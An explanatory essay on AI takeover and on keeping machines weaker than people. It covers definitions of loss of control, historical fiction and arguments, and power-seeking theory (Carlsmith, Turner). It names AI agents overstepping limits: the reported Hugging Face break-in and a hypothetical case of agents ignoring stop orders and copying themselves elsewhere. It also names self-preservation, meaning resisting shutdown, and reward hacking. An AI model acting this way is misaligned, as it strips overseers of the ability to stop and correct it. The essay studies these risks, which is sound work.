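# AI takeover and the idea of keeping machines weaker than people

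## What does it mean for an AI to take power?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems decide what happens in the world and people who object can no longer stop them. Prominent researchers disagree about how seriously to take the idea. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) points to the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, one of computing's highest honours. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take the threat seriously, while Yann LeCun has called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous".

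One old proposal for preventing a takeover is to build machines that are weaker than people in body, intellect or the job they hold. Whether that would work depends partly on what "weaker" means and on what people stand to lose. Intelligence alone doesn't give a machine influence over anything, and a mediocre machine can have influence if it runs a power station.

### How a model becomes an agent

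Engineers train a modern AI model rather than writing out the rules by which it works. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of training. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple, connected processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in its output. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training. They may show it worked examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program scores the model's outputs and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make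 high-scoring outputs more likely.

Nobody directly sets how a trained AI behaves. Nate Soares, interviewed by Yascha Mounk in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, compared training to turning trillions of little knobs trillions of times. He said people understand the process that turns the knobs, but not why the resulting machine can hold a conversation. Soares campaigns against building superhuman AI, but his view on this point is close to the mainstream. Bengio and colleagues also report that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output, and that the score used in training captures only part of what developers want. Largely for these reasons, alignment, the work of making a system pursue what its developers or users intend, is difficult.

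A trained model produces outputs only when something prompts it. Developers turn it into an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, by adding software called scaffolding. The model proposes an action, the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is finished. Agents can read email, browse the web, write code and operate other programs with little human intervention, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

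All of this uses computation, or "compute". Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures a total, whereas a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. Training compute is the total number of operations used to set the model's weights. Inference compute is the number used each time the finished model runs.

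As a rule of thumb, a network that uses all of its *N* weights needs about 2*N* FLOP to process one token (a word or a piece of one), because each weight requires one multiplication and one addition. Training takes roughly three times as much per token, since the algorithm must also work backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to the error. Training on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* FLOP, or 6 × 10²⁴ for 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens. Once trained, the same network needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to produce a reply of 1,000 tokens, and about a hundred times more if it first works through 100,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning. The weights are the same in both cases, but the longer computation may solve a problem that the shorter one gets wrong.

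### Capability is not power

Capability is what a system can do across tasks. Power is control over resources, institutions or people that helps with almost any goal. Bales takes his working definition from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who defines power roughly as anything, such as money, that is useful to many kinds of agent with many kinds of objective. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is very capable at one game but has no power. A clumsy trading program has power if someone gives it the password to a bank's accounts.

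A machine can be given power or can seize it, and high capability matters most for seizure. This distinction also fits the conditions for losing control that Bengio listed as co-chair of a United Nations panel, in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026): a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The environment includes passwords, permissions and network connections, which people can change without altering the model.

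Bales distinguishes two meanings of power. Power-over is the ability to make someone do what they otherwise would not, and power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Someone can gain power-to without anyone else losing power. For example, a researcher who cures cancer and grows rich gains power-to, and so do the patients. The usual argument that AI systems would seek power, because power serves almost any goal, concerns power-to, so it does not automatically follow that anyone else would be worse off. Bales does not find this very reassuring, because a system could use this capacity to gain power over people, or could take resources that people need.

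He separates three kinds of disempowerment that might result:

- Domination is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach has power over the team, but the players consent and benefit, so the coach does not dominate them.
- Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter and friends.
- Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

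People can be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way for a civilisation in which humans have no say. Bales leaves somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment.

### Four definitions and one set of servers

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. By takeover he meant that AI systems with goals "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, Donald Trump included, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. This definition describes the outcome but not how the systems reached it. Bales's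 definition includes both: AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. He sets aside cases where a group of people uses AI to seize power, or where AI makes the world so complex that people can no longer understand or steer it.

Loss of control can be a much smaller event than a takeover. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the UN General Assembly appointed, counts control as lost once people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" a system that acts on its own. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, set a stricter condition, in which systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the UN panel, so the two definitions hardly come from rival camps. The difference matters in practice because only the stricter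 definition excludes a failure that people can repair.

Suppose a company lets AI agents run its servers. The agents install updates, restart failed machines, move customers' data, rent extra capacity when demand rises, and write the managers a daily report. The company has granted the agents all of this power. Three things might go wrong.

| Definition | The agents ignore a stop order for an hour | The agents hold the servers for good | The managers stop reading the reports |
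|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover (Christiano) | No | No, if a government could still remove them | No |
| Disempowerment (Bales) | No | Domination, if the agents coerce people | At most potential domination |
| Loss of control (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI) | Yes, if no other means of stopping them works | Yes | Not at first |
| Loss of control (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025) | No | Yes | No |

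The UN panel's wording sets no minimum duration for a loss of control, so an hour in which nobody can stop the AI agents is enough. If an engineer could have cut the power at any moment and chose to wait, control was never lost. Because the wording includes "reliably", the period after that hour matters too. Agents that ignored one stop order may ignore another, and until somebody finds the cause, the managers have no good reason to trust the stop button.

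Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an op-ed about military systems, proposes a test of control that includes a time limit. Accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain consequential actions outside a system's authorised scope "within the time the mission requires". An hour's delay may be harmless for a photo archive but disastrous for an ambulance dispatcher. The test doesn't require proof that the machine meant to defy anyone. In the op-ed's example, the main screen of a logistics system confirms a stop order while a subordinate agent keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service. This would be a failure of control even if the cause were an ordinary software fault. It would not be a "rogue AI" in the economist Samuel Hammond's sense. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that he reserves the term for a system that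 has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control.

The agents could hold the servers permanently only if something stopped the company from having the power cut off. They might have copied themselves to rented machines elsewhere, or a hospital might depend on the servers, so that nobody dares to switch them off. Both definitions of loss of control then apply, although in the hospital's case one could argue that a path back exists but would do too much harm. If the agents use the hospital's dependence to extract money or obedience, they dominate people in Bales's sense. Christiano's definition is still far from met, since one firm's defeat leaves governments, armies and other firms in charge. The case would begin to look like a takeover only if they too tried and failed to remove the agents, which by then would control much more than some servers.

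Something similar happened on a smaller scale in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a Hindustan Times summit that the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure, which he called a significant loss of control. The incident fits the UN panel's definition but not the stricter one, because people stopped the activity. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, warns that stopping it does not show that people will keep control of more capable agents.

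In the case of the unread reports, the managers can still give orders and the agents still follow them, so no definition of loss of control applies on the day the managers stop reading. But the Hindustan Times lists weakening human monitoring among the ways control is lost gradually. After a year, the managers may not know what orders to give. After five, the staff who could have run the servers by hand may have left, so managers who had simply chosen not to step in would no longer be able to. A workable check is whether the managers could read tomorrow's report, understand it and act on it.

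Bales also attributes to the philosopher Philip Pettit the view that the ability to control someone illegitimately amounts to domination even if nobody uses it. On this view, agents that hold customers' data and answer to no one might already dominate those customers. Bales concentrates instead on domination that someone actually exercises.

If every firm, ministry and court left its reports unread in the same way, the result could match Christiano's end state without anyone seizing power. Bales would call this disempowerment but not takeover. A safeguard that detects only disobedience would miss it, because no agent would have disobeyed.

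### Three ways to exceed people

Most scenarios in which AI suddenly seizes power involve systems well above human level. A human-level AI is about as able as a competent person at most intellectual work, while a superintelligence greatly exceeds people at almost all of it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. Bostrom's example, running at ten thousand times human speed, could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group or system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, much as people are smarter than other animals.

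The company's agents show why the forms need separating. Each agent might be no better than a decent systems engineer, but with enough inference compute the company can run ten thousand copies at once, or run each one at many times human speed, without a cleverer model. Bostrom also thought each form could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, so a limit on quality alone might only delay superintelligence.

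### What a capability cap limits

A capability cap is a deliberate limit on what an AI system can do, or on the resources used to build or run it. Designers can cap physical strength, for example by building a robot that an adult can push over. A cap on strength would not limit AI agents that run on servers, because they have no bodies.

A cap on intellect might mean halting development once a model reaches a certain level on tests, or keeping particular knowledge out of it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data prevented models from acquiring dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge of biological threats.

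The company could also limit the agents' role by letting them recommend changes while a human engineer keeps the administrator's password. This limits the agents' power without reducing their capability. It depends on the engineer actually checking the recommendations and on the agents being unable to get the password.

Computing resources are the easiest of the four to count. A regulator could cap training compute in FLOP, and a company could ration its agents' inference compute. But compute is only a stand-in for capability, and a cap on training does not restrain a developer who uses more compute for inference. Bengio and colleagues note that this may already be weakening rules that use training compute to decide which models need closer risk management.

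## Where does the fear come from?

Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, was one of the first people to argue in print that machines would displace humans. The Press of Christchurch published his argument, a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, on 13 June 1863 under the pen name Cellarius. Over the next 130 years or so, novelists and scientists worked out many of the arguments about takeover that people still use. They also proposed remedies, but few of these people wanted to keep machines and make them weaker.

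### Butler's letter and the Erewhonian ban

Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier, and Butler applied its reasoning to machinery. He suggested that usefulness to people determines which machines survive, as natural selection does for animals. He thought the watch, which descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, might one day drive clocks to extinction. Machines were also improving much faster than any animal or plant. People kept supplying them with "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler expected to do for machines what intellect had done for humans, eventually making humans "the inferior race".

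Butler expected humans to lose their dominance to machines gradually, as more and more people spent their lives tending machinery. He didn't expect the machines to attack anyone. They would depend on people to build, fuel and mend them, so he thought they would treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs.

Butler wrote that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against" machines, with no exceptions. The letter is partly a joke (it also imagines "a fertile union between two steam engines"), but its ending is more serious. Butler argued that if people replied that they could not possibly destroy their machines, this would prove that their servitude had already begun.

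Butler recalled in a later preface that the letter was the first part he wrote of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Erewhon is an imaginary country whose people had advanced machinery until a professor wrote a book predicting that machines would supplant them. The professor warned that machines' having little consciousness now was "no security" against their developing more. He noted that a mollusc doesn't have much either, and that machines had existed for only about five minutes compared with animals. Because he argued from the speed of improvement, nobody could answer him by pointing out that existing machines were weak. Another Erewhonian writer objected that machines are only extra limbs for their owners, but his side lost.

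In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, the Erewhonians destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years and outlaw further improvements. The opponents of machinery win the civil wars that follow, but the fighting nearly ruins the country. Their law works much like a capability cap, and Butler satirizes the problem of where to set it. The parties argue for years over a type of mangle used by washerwomen, and the final cut-off is just early enough to ban it. When the narrator arrives centuries later, officials confiscate his watch. The ban has lasted that long partly because mountains hide Erewhon from countries that kept their machines. At the end of the book, the narrator seeks investors for an expedition to take the Erewhonians to work on sugar plantations in Queensland.

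### Robots that rebel and robots that obey

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague in 1921, introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. The robots are workers made of artificial flesh. Their designer deliberately limited them by leaving out human traits that a labourer does not need, including most feelings. The wife of the factory's director pities them and persuades a company scientist to lift that limit by making a few hundred of them more like people. Robots around the world then revolt and kill all but one human. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about AI as a catastrophic risk, lists the play as an early example of robots destroying the human race.

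Isaac Asimov disliked stories in which a creation turns on its maker, and he called the fear behind them the "Frankenstein complex", after Mary Shelley's 1818 novel. He thought engineers would build safeguards into robots as routinely as cutlers put hilts on knives. His robots are often stronger than people, and their safety depends on three rules built into their brains, which he first set out in full in the story "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first rule. It must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

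In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), Asimov imagined these laws working properly and humans losing control anyway. Four giant computers, called the Machines, plan the world's economy, and human executives carry out their instructions. Engineers can no longer check the Machines' reasoning, because they used each artificial brain to help design the next, for ten rounds. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, notices small faults, such as a surplus of steel and a canal behind schedule. He suspects that executives from an anti-machine movement are ignoring the Machines' instructions.

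The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells Byerley that the Machines have already allowed for this. They caused the faults themselves, to ease those executives out of positions where they could do damage. The First Law requires it, since people would suffer if anyone disabled the Machines, and the Machines now apply the law to humanity as a whole. Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never really had one, and thinks the change may be wonderful.

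The people in the story are disenfranchised in Bales's sense but not incapacitated, since nobody goes hungry. The Machines have no army and no bodies to fight with, but they give advice that people have become used to following. Jack Williamson's earlier story "With Folded Hands" (1947) is grimmer. In Muehlhauser's summary, machines with the directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" interfere in every part of life and lobotomise people who resist.

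### Scientists take up the argument

Alan Turing raised the prospect of machines overtaking people at least twice in 1951, including in a BBC radio talk on 15 May. The talk was one of five by British computing pioneers. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, notes that the series repeatedly reassured listeners that computers were not "electronic brains", with the exception of Turing, who defended the comparison. He also rejected the usual reading of a remark by the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. Turing agreed that a machine does what people order, but argued that they may not know the consequences of their orders.

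Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Turing on what would follow if machines thought better than people. Humans might keep them subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but even then the species "should feel greatly humbled". In a separate lecture, Turing was less confident that turning off the power would work. He pointed out that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. He said they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser), and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Turing cited *Erewhon* to illustrate how this might happen, but he didn't propose following the Erewhonians' example.

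Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought a machine could escape control without being cleverer than people. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that speed could be enough. If a machine finishes acting before its operator understands what it is doing, any correction will come too late. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, the operator of a fast machine may have a working off switch but lack the information he needs to know when to use it.

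In his examples, machines cause harm by pursuing the goals they were given, not by rebelling. A bottle factory runs on a program that maximises output, and its owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. A learning machine for controlling a nuclear war would have to practise on war games, because few people would survive a real war to learn from it. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country. Engineers now call a milder version of this "reward hacking", in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

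Wiener proposed that people's understanding of their machines should develop at the same pace as the machines' performance. Where people cannot step in quickly enough, he wrote, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they "really desire". He also described a trade-off between intelligence and obedience. Slaveholders wanted slaves who were both intelligent and subservient, but Wiener thought that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He gave the example of a clever Greek slave, who must often have controlled his duller Roman master. If he was right, a designer has to give up some usefulness to get more obedience. This makes weaker machines tempting, though Wiener did not recommend them.

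Five years later the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* how machine intelligence might far exceed human intelligence. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

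The conclusion also needs a premise about how large each improvement is. Suppose the first machine improves on its predecessor by 10 points on some scale, and each later gain is half the previous one. The gains are then 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and never total more than 20. An explosion requires gains that shrink more slowly than this or do not shrink at all. Even 20 points might put the machines well beyond people, depending on where they started.

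Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". But the machine would have to be docile already before anyone could trust its advice on keeping it docile. In other papers Good put more weight on the machine's aims. Muehlhauser quotes him writing in 1959 that the important thing was to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 he explained why a switch would not be enough. A machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, choose older men who were not worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Like Asimov's Machines, it would need only people who take its advice.

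Good still favored building the machine. His 1965 paper *Speculations* opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He later changed his mind. In *Our Final Invention* (2013), James Barrat quotes a 1998 autobiographical note in which Good suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He had come to believe that international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover.

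Maxwell Cade had already described that competition in 1966. In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, Cade considered limiting the data that a government's machine receives. The limit would make the machine worse at political and economic decisions, but removing it would surrender the nation to the machine's judgment. Cade thought any country that removed the limit would come to dominate the ones that hesitated. This is an early version of the objection that keeping machines weak puts a country at too great a disadvantage when a rival doesn't do the same.

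Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, brought the fear to a wide British audience in the 1990s. In *Come in humans, your time is up*, Warwick (1997) predicted that human dominance would soon end, because intelligence had put humans above other animals and would put machines above humans. Like Butler, he argued that people's dependence on machines would make them hard to switch off. According to Times Higher Education's *The latest in silicon implants*, he asked people to imagine switching off the internet or the computers that run the stock market.

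Warwick's first remedy was political. The publisher's description of his 1997 book, *March of the Machines*, mentions an "anti-proliferation treaty", which would make him one of the earlier advocates of an international limit. It also says robots could be as intelligent as humans within ten years, but no such robots existed by 2007. He later favoured raising human capability instead of capping that of machines, by having people merge with computers and become cyborgs. Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines* reports that he saw this as the only hope.

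### Does the fear project human ambition onto machines?

Critics have long suspected that people who fear machines are describing themselves. Wiener had stressed that a draughts program written by Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, could beat him after 10 to 20 hours of play. Samuel published a rebuttal in *Science* in 1960, arguing that a machine has no will of its own and produces nothing that people have not put into it.

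The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2015 that AI dystopias project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun supported this objection with evolutionary biology in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that humans want to dominate because they evolved as social primates for whom rank helped survival and reproduction. AI systems have no such history, so greater intelligence would not by itself make them want power.

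Some of the history supports this. The leader of Čapek's robots announces that he wants to be master over people, which is a typically human ambition. Warwick is open to the same criticism. The Independent quotes him asking how people treat less intelligent animals and warning that intelligent robots could not be relied on to be nicer. Butler had used the same comparison to predict that machines would be kind. An analogy that supports both conclusions can't settle much, and both predictions project human behavior onto machines.

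However, the objection doesn't apply to Butler's main argument. His machines have "no evil passions, no jealousy, no avarice", and he says ambition will never torture them. They become dominant because people keep improving them and can't do without them. Asimov's Machines take charge out of concern for human welfare, and Wiener's bottle factory has no feelings about its owner.

People who fear takeover today usually argue that it wouldn't require malice. A system pursuing some goal could remove people because they were in the way. In 2015, Stephen Hawking compared this to an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill while building a hydroelectric dam. Instrumental convergence is the claim that staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so systems with different goals could come into the same conflict with people.

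Wiener showed that harm needs no malice, which answers Pinker's complaint about alpha males but only partly answers Samuel's and LeCun's doubts. The bottle factory stops when its owner finally presses the button. His bankruptcy is an expensive accident, and he would have lost control only if the machinery had kept running. For a single system to take over, it must keep pursuing its goal while people try to correct it, treating their attempts as another obstacle. Wiener did not show that a machine with a badly chosen purpose would resist correction by the people who gave it that purpose.

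## Why would a machine seek power?

Wiener's bottle factory stops when its owner presses the button. A more capable machine might try to prevent this, because it cannot reach its goal, whatever the goal is, once it is off. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made a similar argument in 2008, and Nick Bostrom developed it in a 2012 paper and in *Superintelligence*. "Seeking power" here means only choosing actions because they gain or keep control over things that help achieve a goal.

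The argument has four premises:

1. A highly intelligent machine could have almost any final goal.
2. Some capable machines will make plans to reach their goals, and will understand the world well enough to see what power would do for them.
3. Some of those machines will have goals that their developers did not intend.
4. Power helps with almost any goal, so those machines will usually try to gain and keep power that nobody meant to give them.

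### Goals and the means to reach them

Bostrom held that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a program whose aim is to lose at chess. More intelligence would make it better at losing, but it would not start trying to win, even after it learned what people mean by "good" and "right". Introducing Christiano's lectures in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want are two very different things" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying*, 2026).

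The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible. Carlsmith credits the philosopher David Chalmers with pointing out that intelligence and certain goals could tend to go together in practice. Developers train models on human writing and reward them for helpful answers, so the goals of real systems are unlikely to be a random sample of all possible goals. The thesis counters the claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine must be good, but it gives no reason to expect that such a machine will be bad.

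The more worrying claim is instrumental convergence, the idea that the same means would serve very different ends. Bostrom, following Omohundro, listed several such means: staying in operation, keeping one's current goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources. A machine that designs vaccines and one that designs advertisements could both do more with extra computers, and neither could do anything once switched off.

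Carlsmith distinguishes power-seeking from ordinary malfunction. He imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity only to town A during certain storms. People in town B might die, but the system is not seeking power in his sense. It would be if it hacked into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted the engineers who came to remove it.

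Simple systems have already learned to gather resources that earned them no direct reward. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. The hiders learned to wall themselves in with blocks, and the seekers learned to get over the walls with a ramp. The hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it in the room with them. Carlsmith notes that nobody was trying to discourage this, and it isn't clear how much the players planned, if at all.

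### Carlsmith's forecast

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and turned the general argument into a forecast for 2070. The forecast concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at some of the tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain from power over people. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming all the earlier ones were true, so that he could multiply the probabilities.

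| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
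| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. In a note of May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith asked readers not to rely heavily on these numbers. When he put in low and high guesses for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The number of premises can also distort the total. A forecaster who gives every step 90% because they are reluctant to go higher will get 73% from three steps and 35% from ten, even if the steps describe the same events. Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though by then he was used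 to his first set of numbers.

Christiano's figures are personal judgments too. In September 2026 he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In his first Hinton Lecture that November, he said that a takeover would be about as likely as not if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real chance was much lower, because he did not expect them to go that fast.

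Carlsmith was least sure of two premises, giving each a 40% probability. One was that power-seeking would grow until it disempowered everyone, which depends on whether people could stop it. The other depends on what goals developers can train into a machine. He thought it plausible that strongly selecting against visible power-seeking during training would help a lot.

### A theorem about staying on

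In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to answer the charge of projection with a proof. They used Markov decision processes, standard mathematical models in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function assigns each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

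Suppose a machine can either switch itself off for good or stay on and settle permanently in a library, a workshop or a garden. It maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so only the state it ends up in matters. Being off has a reward like any other state, and the model adds no penalty for it.

If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Staying on is therefore optimal in three draws out of four, on average. If the machine could settle in any of a thousand places by staying on, then staying on would be optimal in 1,000 draws out of 1,001.

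The theorem doesn't need random draws. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 10, 3, 2 and 1 to the four states. The off state gets the 10 in six of them, and staying on is optimal in the other 18. More generally, whenever a reward function makes being off the best outcome, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for another state, such as the library, makes staying on best. Being off therefore can't be best in more than half of the arrangements. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

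Turner and colleagues define a state's power, roughly, as the best reward an agent can reach from it, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, the off state scores 1/2, the average of one draw, and being on scores 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. They also apply the theorem to Pac-Man. If a ghost is about to kill the player on the left, most reward functions favour going right, even ones that look nothing like the game's real scoring, because the player can reach thousands of different outcomes by staying alive but only one by dying.

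More power is not always optimal, even in this model. Turner and colleagues construct a case in which one route keeps three endings open and another keeps two of those three open. The first route offers more power but takes longer to reach the two endings they share. With random rewards, the second route is optimal two-thirds of the time.

Turner and colleagues wrote that their results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". They noted that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, although they expected their main conclusions to carry over. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) removes the requirement of optimality and extends the result to a wide range of "retargetable" decision procedures, meaning that changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect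 them to different outcomes.

The remaining problem is that developers don't choose reward functions at random. A developer who wants a machine to shut down on request will try to make doing so earn the highest reward, and we can't tell whether she will succeed by counting the other functions she might have written. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers try to specify good rewards, but replied that this may be hard. A trained model may also pursue something other than the reward it was trained on, or nothing in particular.

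### Do random goals favour power?

Even when an agent's goals are random, the case that it will seek power is less clear if it can't be sure what its choices will lead to. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses standard decision theory to study an agent with randomly chosen desires. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. It would also lean towards choices that give it more options later, simply because more of its possible plans begin that way.

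These leanings can conflict. Suppose the machine that stays on is sent at random to the library, the workshop or the garden, and can't choose between them. Staying on is then worth the average of the three rewards instead of the best of them. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that average beats the reward for being off only half the time, so staying on no longer has an advantage.

Chance can even count against an option. In a choice between two certain outcomes and a coin toss between two others, with the same evenly spread rewards, the coin toss is best only about 29% of the time, rather than one time in three, because an average is seldom extreme. Keeping options open usually means leaving more to chance. In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which of the two biases would be stronger in a particular decision. He also said that the way he spreads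 probabilities over possible desires was the weakest point of his approach, and invited critics to propose a better way.

The right spread of goals depends on which goals training tends to produce. Researchers have to study trained systems to learn this, because they can't work it out from the mathematics.

David Thorstad, another philosopher, objects to a step that Bostrom's reasoning would still need even if everyone agreed about the probabilities. Bostrom inferred that an agent will pursue power from the claim that power would help it reach its goals. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad treats these as separate claims. A fortune would help most people get most of what they want, but few of them organise their lives around getting one.

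Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom needs to explain what it means for power to "promote" a goal. If anything that raises the chance of success counts, then robbing a bank promotes winning tomorrow's chess match, since the money could pay for a coach tonight. Such a loose definition makes convergence easy to establish but is little help in predicting what a chess player will do.

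Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational machine would protect its goals from change. Gallow finds some bias toward doing so. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require a machine to protect its goals. This part of the dispute is about what rationality requires, so no experiment on a language model would resolve it.

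### How single-minded would the machine be?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022), who founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts that useful machines will pursue goals in the way the argument requires. She accepts that a "utility maximiser" would often be dangerous. Such a machine always takes the action with the best expected outcome by some fixed measure, so it has a reason to control anything that affects the outcome. She gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes until there wasn't enough energy for both projects.

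No physical system can be a perfect maximiser, because the calculations are too large. Grace describes a spectrum that starts with a thermostat. A better thermostat might also open and close the windows. Much further along, a system might buy research or build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Humans are on this spectrum too, and Grace thinks they are close enough to maximisers to be alarming.

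A machine could be useful while being only slightly more goal-directed than a thermostat. Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a vast number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to do so, and none of its rules would lead it to improve itself. She calls such systems "weak pseudo-agents". Buyers may prefer them, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. A system running Walmart might plan and forecast well and still never consider manipulating everyone's brains, because it only behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable.

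Grace described a possible future in which customers mostly want systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. By 2026 companies were selling agents, which weakens this part of the argument because it shows real demand for systems that act towards goals. But these systems aren't necessarily close to maximisers, since an agent that books a flight may have no tendency to do anything beyond booking it.

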